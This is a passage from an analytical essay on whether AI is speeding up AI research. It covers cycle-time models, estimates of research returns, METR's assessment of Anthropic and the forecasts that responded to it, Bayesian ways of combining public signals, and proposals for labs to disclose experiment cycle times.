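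| *q* | *g* | Change in pace per cycle | Total gain in 50 weeks, in multiples of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | Falls by 12.5% | 3.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | None | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | Rises by 12.5% | 10 |
| 0.8 | 1 | Rises by 25% | No limit |

In the third row, the pace rises without limit and the lab still ends up with only ten times its first gain.

*g* could be below 1 for ordinary reasons. Researchers tend to try the most promising ideas first, so later ones add less. A lab can also shorten its cycle by running smaller experiments, but it may learn less from each one.

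In practice, cycles can't shrink to two hours, because some experiments need long runs. Marin's shuffling problem, for instance, only showed up after 30,000 training steps. If 2 of the 10 weeks are a training run that nothing can shorten, and the other 8 weeks shrink by a fifth each cycle, the first four cycles last 10, 8.4, 7.1 and 6.1 weeks, and no cycle is ever shorter than 2 weeks. The first *n* cycles take 2*n* + 40(1 − 0.8<sup>*n*</sup>) weeks. This total has no upper limit, so an infinite number of cycles no longer fits into 50 weeks or any other finite period.

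With *g* at 0.9, this lab's pace rises for eight cycles and peaks in about week 49, at 30% above where it started. It then declines, and from the fifteenth cycle, which begins in week 67, the lab is slower than it was at the start. For most of a year, its figures would have looked like the beginning of an explosion. Even if *g* were 1, so that ideas never got worse, the pace would level off at five times the original.

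### Do better models make research easier faster than it gets harder?

The model above takes *q* and *g* as given. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) try to estimate something close to them from data. They ask what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the number of chips stayed fixed. Software here means everything except hardware, such as training methods, data and the tools built around a model. They count software as having doubled when the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, or when the researchers become better by an equivalent amount.

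Their example starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, software efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. Returns diminish in both cases, since each doubling needs more papers than the last, but in the second case the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed. If that pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into 8 months.

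The paper sums this up in a single number, *r*, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent on it doubles. The next doubling takes 2<sup>1/*r*</sup> times as much work as the last, and twice as many AI researchers share it. Treating each doubling as one cycle with *g* = 1 therefore gives

*q* = 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup>

The doublings get shorter if *r* is above 1 and longer if it is below 1. Before full automation, *r* describes human research, so it can be estimated from past progress.

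| Field | Estimate of *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last, if AI did all the research |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | about 0.6 |

All but the last estimate come from Epoch AI. Image recognition is closest to today's AI models, and its value is nearly the same as the 0.8 in the example with 10-week cycles. But the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are consistent with either a fizzle or an explosion. Epoch AI also measured research effort by counting people who had published relevant papers. If a growing share of researchers worked at companies that don't publish, effort grew faster than the count, and the true *r* is lower.

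Eth and Davidson estimate that *r* for AI software is around 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. This range partly reflects upward adjustments for two things that data on training efficiency miss: improvements made after the main training, and new capabilities. Each adjustment might double *r*. Adjusting upward seems reasonable, but the size of the adjustments is mostly judgment, and without them it is much less clear that *r* is above 1. Eth and Davidson also expect *r* to fall eventually, as software approaches whatever limit the hardware sets.

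Even in a fizzle, outsiders could see a sudden jump in pace at first. By the paper's guess, full automation might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling then took a month and *r* were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year, even though each doubling took longer than the last.

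None of this applies directly to 2026, because people still do or direct much of the research. An *r* above 1 means that the loop would accelerate if AI did all the research, but we can infer little from it about how strong the loop is while AI does part of the work.

### How much progress does faster labour buy?

The main objection to a software explosion is that researchers need chips as well as ideas. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the chips, most of the new researchers would be waiting for their experiments to run. Eth and Davidson accept that fixed compute and long training runs would slow progress, but reply that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster on the same hardware.

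How much this matters depends on the research production function, an equation that gives the speed of research from the amounts of labour and compute. Redwood Research proposes

speed of software progress = labour<sup>0.55</sup> × experiment compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Each quantity is a multiple of its level without AI. Labour is measured as serial speed, so a value of X means that every employee does everything X times faster, including thinking and sitting in meetings. Hiring X times as many people would help much less, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

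In this calculation, about two-thirds of AI progress comes from software and the rest from larger training runs, so the overall pace is two-thirds of the software speed plus one-third. If labour becomes 4 times as fast and compute for experiments doesn't change, software progress becomes 2.14 times as fast and overall progress 1.76 times as fast. To double the overall pace, labour would have to become 5.3 times as fast. Redwood Research understands the equivalent figure in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to be about 8 times.

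In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had put the requirement much higher, at roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Its staff had reported an uplift of 4x, so the requirement would be about 40x. At 40x, the formula gives an overall pace of 5.4, although Redwood Research does not trust the formula at that level.

The exponents are guesses too. Redwood Research considers 0.7 or 0.3 for labour somewhat plausible, and with those values, doubling the pace would require labour to be 3.7 or 21 times as fast, respectively. In all these versions, extra labour always helps, though by less and less. A stricter assumption is that labour and compute can't replace each other at all. If labour is 55% of the work and computing 45%, Amdahl's law applies again, and software progress can never exceed 1/0.45, or about 2.2, times its current pace.

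| Labour speed | Overall pace, Redwood Research's formula | Overall pace, if labour can't replace compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 12x | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 40x | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 1.8 |

METR's estimates imply that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. For that speed-up, labour would have to be 3.7 times as fast by the formula, or over 14 times as fast if it can't replace compute. Anthropic's staff reported 12x in October. Taken literally, that figure would fit the second case much better, and AI would already have delivered nearly all the speed-up it can until Anthropic gets more chips for experiments. But the 12x comes from informal Slack polls, so the match may mean little.

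Cotra explains the same 12x differently. In her calculation, doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. She gives labour and compute equal weight, so labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after some months each new improvement takes more work. Taking this into account, she puts the labour uplift needed today at around 10x.

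A survey at OpenAI points to a much smaller effect. In November, OpenAI reported what its researchers would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If a team of 6 with agents is worth a team of 10 without them, the agents are worth a 1.7-fold increase in staff. By Redwood Research's formula, losing 30% of compute would offset only a 1.3-fold increase in the speed of labour. These are hypothetical trades at a different company, and people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues. Still, the answers are hard to reconcile with a twelvefold gain.

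### Who gets the credit for extra chips?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but a lab also needs compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. Accounting for this puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%, compared with METR's guess of about 80%.

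Redwood Research's formula, which Tadepalli also uses, shows how this can happen. Suppose AI makes labour 2.5 times faster and experiment compute also grows 2.5-fold, which together double the overall pace. Faster labour alone would have raised the pace to 1.44 times its original level, so if labour is counted first, AI accounts for 44% of the increase. More compute alone would have raised it to 1.34 times, so if compute is counted first, AI accounts for the remaining 66%. Neither split is uniquely correct, because each input makes the other more useful.

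If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI also caused the purchase. The loop would still exist, but it would run through budgets and chip deliveries, which take much longer than a software update. It would also be easier to stop, and Tadepalli concludes that the argument favours regulation restricting research compute.

### A single jump or a loop?

Five days after METR's report came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the best-known response to it, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They work with the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. They take METR's figures to mean that AI alone speeds up progress 1.7 times, about five months ahead of that scenario. Their August forecasts had put the chance of such a pace by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their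 model.

All six now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

On the same day, Ben Norman, Joshua Landes and Harry Waterman of the publication Scheme argued that a one-time jump fits METR's data as well as a self-feeding loop does. Globaia writes that if the present pace of about 2x holds, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the earlier rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures model gives four to five years, with some chance of much more. Globaia reports that Norman, Landes and Waterman think superintelligence would arrive around 2030 instead of 2027 if one bigger training run caused the jump and the real speed-up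 is 1.2x to 1.5x.

The phrase "one-time jump" covers several possibilities. A single large training run could raise the level of Anthropic's models once, after which they would improve at the old pace. The unreleased models in METR's data count against this, as thezvi argues, because they kept gaining after Mythos Preview. They don't count against a single step in pace, where progress becomes twice as fast and stays that way, because such a step would produce a straight, steeper line through the new models.

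In a third version, AI raises research effort once and then gives no further increase. Cotra's point about easy ideas implies that the faster pace would then fade. Suppose a lab's total past research effort doubles every year through hiring and new chips, and software doubles *r* times for each of those doublings. AI then quadruples the lab's current research effort, which keeps growing at the old rate from that higher level.

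| Year after the jump | Total effort at the end, compared with the start | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 times | 2.3 |
| 2 | 13 times | 1.4 |
| 3 | 29 times | 1.2 |
| 4 | 61 times | 1.1 |

The pace more than doubles in the first year, whatever the value of *r*, and then returns to the old rate. The lab ends up permanently two years ahead of where it would have been. In this example, keeping the pace at twice the old rate would require AI to double the lab's research effort again every year. So expecting today's pace to hold already assumes that AI keeps becoming more useful to researchers. METR's series covers only about one year since the break, and one year at twice the old pace is also consistent with a temporary jump like this one.

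The short timelines don't depend entirely on a loop, either. The simplest method in the AI Futures update extrapolates research taste, the judgment of which experiments are worth running, in a straight line at its recent pace. It assumes no further speed-up and still predicts a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. To reject that prediction, someone who accepts Scheme's doubts about the loop would also have to dispute the recent slope or the link between index points and research taste.

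The other methods give dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. The earliest comes from keeping only the runs of the full model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times in November 2026. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 times in May moves the predicted date later, because the uplift then grows more slowly than in most of the runs kept at first. The latest date comes from the uplift that staff report.

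*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the August forecast by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), describes the method for uplift in more detail. It extrapolates uplift minus 1, since an uplift of 1 means no help. In the Slack polls, Anthropic's uplift rose from about 6x to 12x in a few months, so the extrapolated value rose from about 5 to 11. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that their timelines hadn't changed much, but three months later a report on one company was the biggest single reason for a large revision. They call their analysis of where the old model went wrong highly preliminary.

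Others changed their forecasts less. The blogger behind thezvi agrees with the direction of the update in *Quickly, There's No Time*, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who wrote that METR's report "is missing too much". Cotra, who is among the most alarmed, similarly told the magazine's readers that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence.

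### Can the loop run without people?

METR found that AI at Anthropic mostly assists researchers, so METR's report is evidence about the speed-up and possibly the loop, but not about a loop without people. OpenAI has published more on how much agents do alone. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. OpenAI concludes that people remain central to the work.

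A research cycle is a chain of such tasks, so an agent's chance of completing it without help falls with each task. If a cycle consisted of five two-to-four-hour tasks and the agent had a 46% chance on each, it would complete all five without help about 2% of the time. To finish half of its cycles alone, it would need a success rate of 87% per task. These estimates are somewhat too pessimistic because they assume that failures are independent and that the agent can't notice and repair them. The tasks the agent does worst would also limit the whole cycle. OpenAI's agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but at only 35% of those that involve launching them and 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that serve its models.

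In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data of this kind to challenge the forecasts in AI 2027 and extensions of METR's time-horizon trend. He compares their predictions with the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in real work. Between June and October, this length grew much more slowly than predicted, and he finds that the gap is widening. He argues that real research is messier than benchmarks, which favour tasks that a computer can mark.

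This is a strong objection to any forecast that derives a date for full automation from a benchmark curve. It is weaker against METR's finding, because Naam has little comparable data from Anthropic and a researcher can work much faster even with an agent that fails half the time. Progress at 80% reliability can also be slow while other measures rise quickly, as the doubling on two-to-four-hour tasks shows. The objection is stronger against the AI Futures forecasts, because a superhuman researcher has to do the messy parts too.

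### What to watch for

Another year of scores would help to separate the readings. Assume that 15 points on Anthropic's index represent a year of progress at the earlier pace. Anthropic's models would then gain about 21 points in the next year if research effort jumped once and the benefit is fading, about 29 if the current pace holds, and perhaps 60 to 75 in the loop that the AI Futures model describes. The loop would be easy to recognize. But METR's interval for the past year already runs from about 22 to 42 points, so a fading jump and a steady pace could be hard to tell apart, especially on benchmarks that the best models have nearly maxed out.

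Repeating METR's pilot with each new model would test the loop more directly. If each of the next two models after Fable 5 were again 1.8 times as useful as its predecessor on a comparable task, AI's help would be compounding. If the ratio shrank towards 1 while cycle times stayed short, the lab would have had one large speed-up. Trials that used real research questions would be better than trials that used a script with a measurable runtime, but they would take longer and need many more participants.

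It would also help to know how much compute Anthropic's researchers use for experiments. If the pace kept rising while that amount grew no faster than usual, extra chips would be unlikely to explain the rise, which would be evidence against the strict version of the compute objection. If progress levelled off until a new data centre opened, that would support the objection. Cunningham and colleagues want labs to provide a breakdown of research spending, which would make this check possible.

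Trends at other labs could help distinguish the effect of one exceptional training run at Anthropic from that of better AI assistance. The training run would leave OpenAI's and Google's trends unchanged, while better AI assistance should speed up any lab with similarly good internal models. METR gets a lower figure of 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, but so far this is too ambiguous to settle the question.

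Evidence of a loop running without people would differ from all of these. In Anthropic's automation index, some tasks would have to reach level 5, including choosing what to work on. None of the work was at that level in August. OpenAI's intervention rate would have to fall close to zero on long tasks. Both could happen without the cycle getting shorter, because a loop run entirely by AI could be slower than the one it replaced.

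## How can an outsider combine the signals into an estimate?

Release dates, staff statements and an evaluator's findings are all related to a lab's cycle time, but none of them measures it. An outsider can combine them using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Anyone who uses it has to write down how weak they think the evidence is, though the theorem doesn't make weak evidence stronger.

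### From a signal to a probability

The estimate needs a fixed quantity and a fixed baseline. For example, an outsider could ask whether the lab's median cycle time, for experiments of similar size, at least halved between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Labs use different baselines, so a lab could meet one threshold and miss another. Chan and colleagues quote an Anthropic threshold that compares a year's progress with the years 2018–2024, and an OpenAI threshold that compares researchers' work with 2024.

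The next step is to list rival explanations. Suppose an invented lab has doubled its release cadence. It may have halved its cycle time, but it may also have developed more models side by side or released smaller improvements. The outsider needs a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the signal if the cycle halved, divided by the chance of seeing it if the cycle didn't. These are invented estimates for the case where the cycle didn't halve:

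| What the lab did instead | Chance of this | Chance that cadence then doubles | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed more models at once | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Released smaller improvements | 20% | 45% | 9% |
| Neither | 50% | 6% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | | 30% |

If the cycle did halve, the outsider puts the chance of a doubled release cadence at 39%, only slightly above the 30% if it did not, because faster experiments often improve models without changing their release dates. The likelihood ratio is 39/30, or 1.3.

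The update itself is one multiplication, using odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't):

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Say the outsider's prior, the probability before any of this evidence, was 30%. That is odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.3 gives odds of 0.56, or a probability of 36%, so the doubled cadence raises the estimate by six percentage points.

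An evaluator then gets access to a sample of the lab's experiment logs and reports that the time from proposal to verdict has halved. The outsider expects such a report with a probability of 60% if the cycle really halved and 15% if it didn't, since the sample might contain unusually small experiments. The ratio is 4, the odds rise to 2.2, and the probability to 69%. (The other 31% is not the chance that nothing changed. It includes a cycle that became 40% shorter.)

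METR's assessment of Anthropic would warrant a ratio below 4 here, because the faster pace of improvement it found could also come from running more experiments at once. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The 69% looks more precise than it is, because the prior and both ratios are judgments. Keeping the ratio of 1.3 for cadence and varying the other two numbers gives this:

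| Prior | Inside measurement, ratio 2 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 31% | 48% | 65% |
| 30% | 53% | 69% | 82% |
| 50% | 72% | 84% | 91% |

An outsider who considers all of these inputs reasonable should report a range of about 30% to 90%. Even well-informed people can begin with expectations that differ greatly from later evidence. For example, thezvi recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate.

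It helps to write down the likelihood ratio before the evidence arrives. Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants who expected fast progress and those who expected slow progress could both explain away contrary results. If a model had trouble using a mouse and keyboard, those who expected slow progress could see a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could see a software problem that someone would soon fix. If a result is equally likely under both views, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

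### Three trackers are not three signals

Suppose three websites count the invented lab's releases and all report a doubling. Treating the reports as independent means multiplying the odds by 1.3 three times, or by 2.2 in total. The probability then rises from 30% to 48%, instead of the 36% a single report would give, and the inside measurement raises it to 79% instead of 69%.

This is a mistake because the three sites counted the same launches. A second tracker protects against errors in the first, so it can make an outsider surer that the cadence doubled. But even certainty that it had doubled would only justify a ratio of 1.3, so adding more trackers can't justify a higher one.

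The ratio for a second signal should compare its chances *given that the first has already appeared*. If one tracker reports a doubling, a second probably will too, with a chance of perhaps 95% if the cycle halved and 94% if it didn't. That ratio is 1.01, close enough to 1 to ignore.

Signals that look different can share a cause. Treating the three capability measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's tests as separate signs of faster research would count one change, the arrival of reasoning models, three times. Benchmark makers also choose tasks that separate the current best models, so several measures can change trend at the same time because the benchmarks changed.

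Todd combined more varied evidence when he asked whether AI progress had begun to accelerate. He looked at benchmark scores, how much more productive AI had made researchers, and the price of computing, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips grows slowly. He judged that researchers had become noticeably more productive, though probably not enough for a large acceleration, and that computing prices might be rising. These measures come from different data, so an error in one wouldn't affect the others, but they aren't fully independent. One good new model could both make researchers more productive and attract customers, which would increase demand for computing and raise its price.

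### Hiring, computing, code, test models and staff

Several other public signals bear on research speed, and most deserve a ratio close to 1.

Research hiring is fairly easy to follow, since outsiders can estimate headcounts from LinkedIn, but automation can increase or reduce it. A lab whose agents do most of the engineering may need fewer junior engineers. Chan and colleagues point out that AI can also make each researcher more valuable until automation is complete, so a lab may hire more people. The mix of jobs may be more informative than the total. According to Toner and colleagues, a lab that dismissed entry-level engineers and hired research scientists might expect to automate the engineering soon. They warn that this signal could come late, because a company can reduce people's role before it changes whom it hires.

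Spending on compute has a similar problem. Chan and colleagues propose tracking compute's share of research spending, which should rise as AI replaces human work. If a lab spends $6 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on the rest of its research, the share is 75%. If the price of compute then goes up by half, the share rises to 82% even though the research hasn't changed. The split of a lab's compute between internal and customer use would be better evidence. Both uses grow as a company grows, so a rise in internal use relative to customer use would suggest automation. Outsiders can rarely see this split, and in 2024 many frontier labs stopped disclosing even the compute for their main training runs.

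Public code repositories mostly show a lab's products and tools, because labs keep the code for their main training runs private. Outsiders occasionally get a total, such as Anthropic's figure of eight times as much merged code per engineer. Kwa (2026), in a METR note, argues that if the new lines are as useful as the old ones, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with him. The result depends heavily on how useful the new lines are. For example, if research output is code<sup>0.4</sup> × other work<sup>0.6</sup>, eight times as much code raises output 2.3-fold, or 1.7-fold if the average line is only half as useful, but neither number measures cycle time.

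Labs sometimes test unreleased models on public comparison websites under invented names. If users can show that such a model later became a known product, the release lag was at least the time between its appearance on the site and its release. A model that appears on 1 June and comes out on 20 June had a lag of at least 19 days. The identification is often a guess, though. A lab can also test five variants of one model, which would look like a burst of research, or test a model that it never releases.

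Staff statements are the most direct of these signals, and Toner and colleagues rate researchers' impressions as feasible to collect and especially valuable. But people tend to overestimate how much AI speeds up work, as METR's first trial with software developers showed. Outside experts overestimated it by even more than the developers did. Economists predicted that AI would make the tasks 39% shorter and machine learning experts predicted 38%, but it slowed the work down, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show how much AI helps now.

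In a May note on surveys of AI use, METR (2026) still considers them useful because they are cheap, cover many people and are easy to run inside AI companies. A survey repeated with the same wording may also measure changes more reliably than levels. If staff always overestimate by half, a reported rise from 3x to 6x still means the true figure doubled. But the bias can change as people get used to the tools and expect more from them.

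### What happens when labs know that a signal is watched

A signal loses value when the people it describes have a reason to change it, which economists call Goodhart's law. In the worked example, a doubled cadence had a 39% chance if the cycle halved and a 30% chance if it didn't. Suppose investors start to reward frequent releases, and half of all labs respond by splitting each release in two, whatever happens in their research. The chances rise to 69.5% and 65%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 1.3 to 1.07. The release count would be as accurate as before but almost useless as evidence of research speed.

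Labs have reasons both to overstate and to understate their figures. Toner and colleagues note that companies may share information selectively to attract investment, which favours signs of speed. Chan and colleagues expect that a company could also understate how much it has automated, to avoid government intervention. Individual researchers may do the same to protect their reputations, if colleagues think less of decisions made with AI's help. An outsider therefore can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount.

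Saying that an estimate is below a threshold doesn't show how close it is. The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the speed-up from AI below 2x, the threshold in the company's safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

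The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and nothing here shows an intention to mislead. But readers couldn't tell from it whether the company was at 1.2 or at 1.97. When a lab compares a figure to a threshold, it should publish the estimate and its uncertainty, not just whether the figure is above or below the threshold.

Incentives inside the company can also distort its figures. Anthropic says it doesn't reward employees for the number of lines of code they write, which removes one obvious reason to inflate that count. That could change if the company started advertising the figure to investors every quarter.

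### How to measure the cycle directly

A lab could measure its cycle time by recording the date of each experiment's written proposal, the date of the decision, the compute used, and whether the lab accepted, rejected or abandoned the idea. It could then report the median cycle time and the 90th percentile (the time within which nine out of ten experiments get a decision) for each size of experiment.

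The median and the 90th percentile are both necessary because quick and slow experiments can change differently. Suppose 80 of a lab's 100 experiments take 4 days and the other 20 take 30 days. Coding agents cut the quick ones to 2 days, but the slow ones still have to wait for chips. The median halves, while the 90th percentile stays at 30 days. If the lab published only the median, it would appear to have halved its cycle time, even though the experiments that need the most compute take as long as before.

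Reporting by experiment size prevents a shift towards small experiments from looking like faster research. The compute figure helps readers avoid crediting AI with a speedup that came from extra chips, since a lab can finish the same experiment in half the time by using twice as many.

Counting abandoned ideas can change the median time to a verdict a great deal. Suppose a lab has 100 proposals. It reaches a verdict on 30 within 4 days, 50 within 12 days and 60 within 20, and drops the other 40 undecided. The median is about 4 days for the 60 decided proposals but 12 days for all 100, since half of them had a verdict by then. The 90th percentile for all 100 doesn't exist, so the lab would also have to report the share that never got a decision. Otherwise, it could improve its figures by leaving out its slowest experiments.

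Labs could still cheat, for instance by writing the proposal only when the code is ready. To catch this, an auditor could compare a sample of proposals with the messages in which researchers first discussed the ideas. The auditor could also check the reported numbers against Little's law, which says that the average number of experiments under way equals the number finished per day times the mean cycle time in days. A lab that finishes 10 experiments a day with a mean cycle time of 5 days should have about 50 under way. If it reports 100, at least one of the numbers is wrong, unless the lab is growing or shrinking fast.

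Cycle time would be a useful addition to the fourteen metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed in March 2026. The table lists the metrics that are closest to cycle time or would help explain a change in it, with the paper's ratings of how sensitive the information is.

| Metric | What it would add | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | How fast useful ideas accumulate, whatever their cycle time | Low to moderate |
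| How researchers spend their time | Which steps take up people's hours | Low to moderate |
| Staff views on productivity | Where researchers think AI helps | Low |
| Headcount and performance of researchers | Whether more people explain more experiments | Moderate to high |
| How the lab divides its compute | Whether more chips explain faster experiments | High |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether spending is moving from people to machines | Moderate |

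Chan and colleagues warn that such metrics could miss the most important change. A lab might automate nearly everything but still have to wait for people to choose research directions. Automating that last step could speed up progress dramatically but would hardly change a measure of how much work AI does. Cycle time would show the change if the wait came between proposing an idea and reaching a verdict on it. It would miss a shortage of good proposals, because it is measured only from when someone states an idea.

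Toner and colleagues drew up their own list of indicators in January 2026. They marked measurements of research progress, such as the compute needed to reach a fixed training result, as feasible and especially valuable, and the size and sophistication of the tasks that labs delegate to AI as valuable but not as easy to collect. The time from idea to verdict isn't on their list either, although labs that already log experiments could probably produce it with little extra work.

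### Who could get the figures?

Cycle time would probably count as moderately to highly sensitive on Chan and colleagues' scale. For such figures, they suggest that labs report confidentially to governments and that only industry totals be published. This is hard to do with medians, because nobody can calculate the industry's median from three labs' medians. Labs could instead report how many experiments got a verdict within one day, three days, ten days and so on, and a government could add up the counts. With only three labs, though, each could subtract its own counts from the published totals and learn its two rivals' combined counts.

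Toner and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which companies give details to the government and a summary to the public. They also report a concern about mandatory disclosure from workshop participants with government experience, who said that labs were willing to share information informally and that strict legal duties could put lawyers in charge of what labs share.

Outside evaluators are another possibility. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish wrote that reviewers get a clearer picture when they have more access, and gave this as a reason for the embedded evaluators Anthropic has promised. An evaluator who worked inside a lab for a year could calculate how much the median cycle time had changed and publish only the ratio, which would reveal much less to rivals than the number of days.

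Existing laws don't require anything close to this. California's SB 53 makes large developers describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A lab could comply fully without disclosing how long any of its experiments took. New York's RAISE Act is mainly about safety plans and reports of serious incidents, which don't cover research speed either.

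The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of compute, which could help explain a change in cycle time but wouldn't show that one had happened. Toner and colleagues conclude that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI do little to make the automation of AI research visible. They add that the AI Act may not cover models that a company uses only internally and outside the EU, which are the ones most likely to speed up its research.

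### A forecasting question that could be resolved

A forecasting question about cycle time at OpenAI or Anthropic would probably have no answer when it came due, because neither company publishes the figure. Marin, the open project whose experiments each have a public thread, makes a smaller question possible:

> Will the median decision time for Marin's small experiments be at most half as long for public threads opened from January to June 2027 as for those opened from January to June 2026? Small experiments are those with planned training compute below 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Decision time runs from the opening of the experiment's thread to a posted decision to accept or reject the idea, and threads without a decision after 90 days count as 90 days. The question is void if either period has fewer than 30 such threads.

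Anyone could check the answer on 1 October 2027, when the last threads will have had their 90 days. The baseline period is already over, so nobody can slow down work in it to make the later period look better. The size limit keeps a few long training runs from determining the result, and the 90-day rule keeps neglected ideas in the count. An automatic notice that a thread is stale wouldn't count as a decision.

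If Marin, a small team with mostly public tools, halved its cycle, that would raise the probability that frontier labs have done the same, since they have better internal models and far more chips. Failure to halve it would be weaker evidence that frontier labs haven't either, because Marin's experiments may be delayed by waiting for people or borrowed computers in ways that a frontier lab's aren't.
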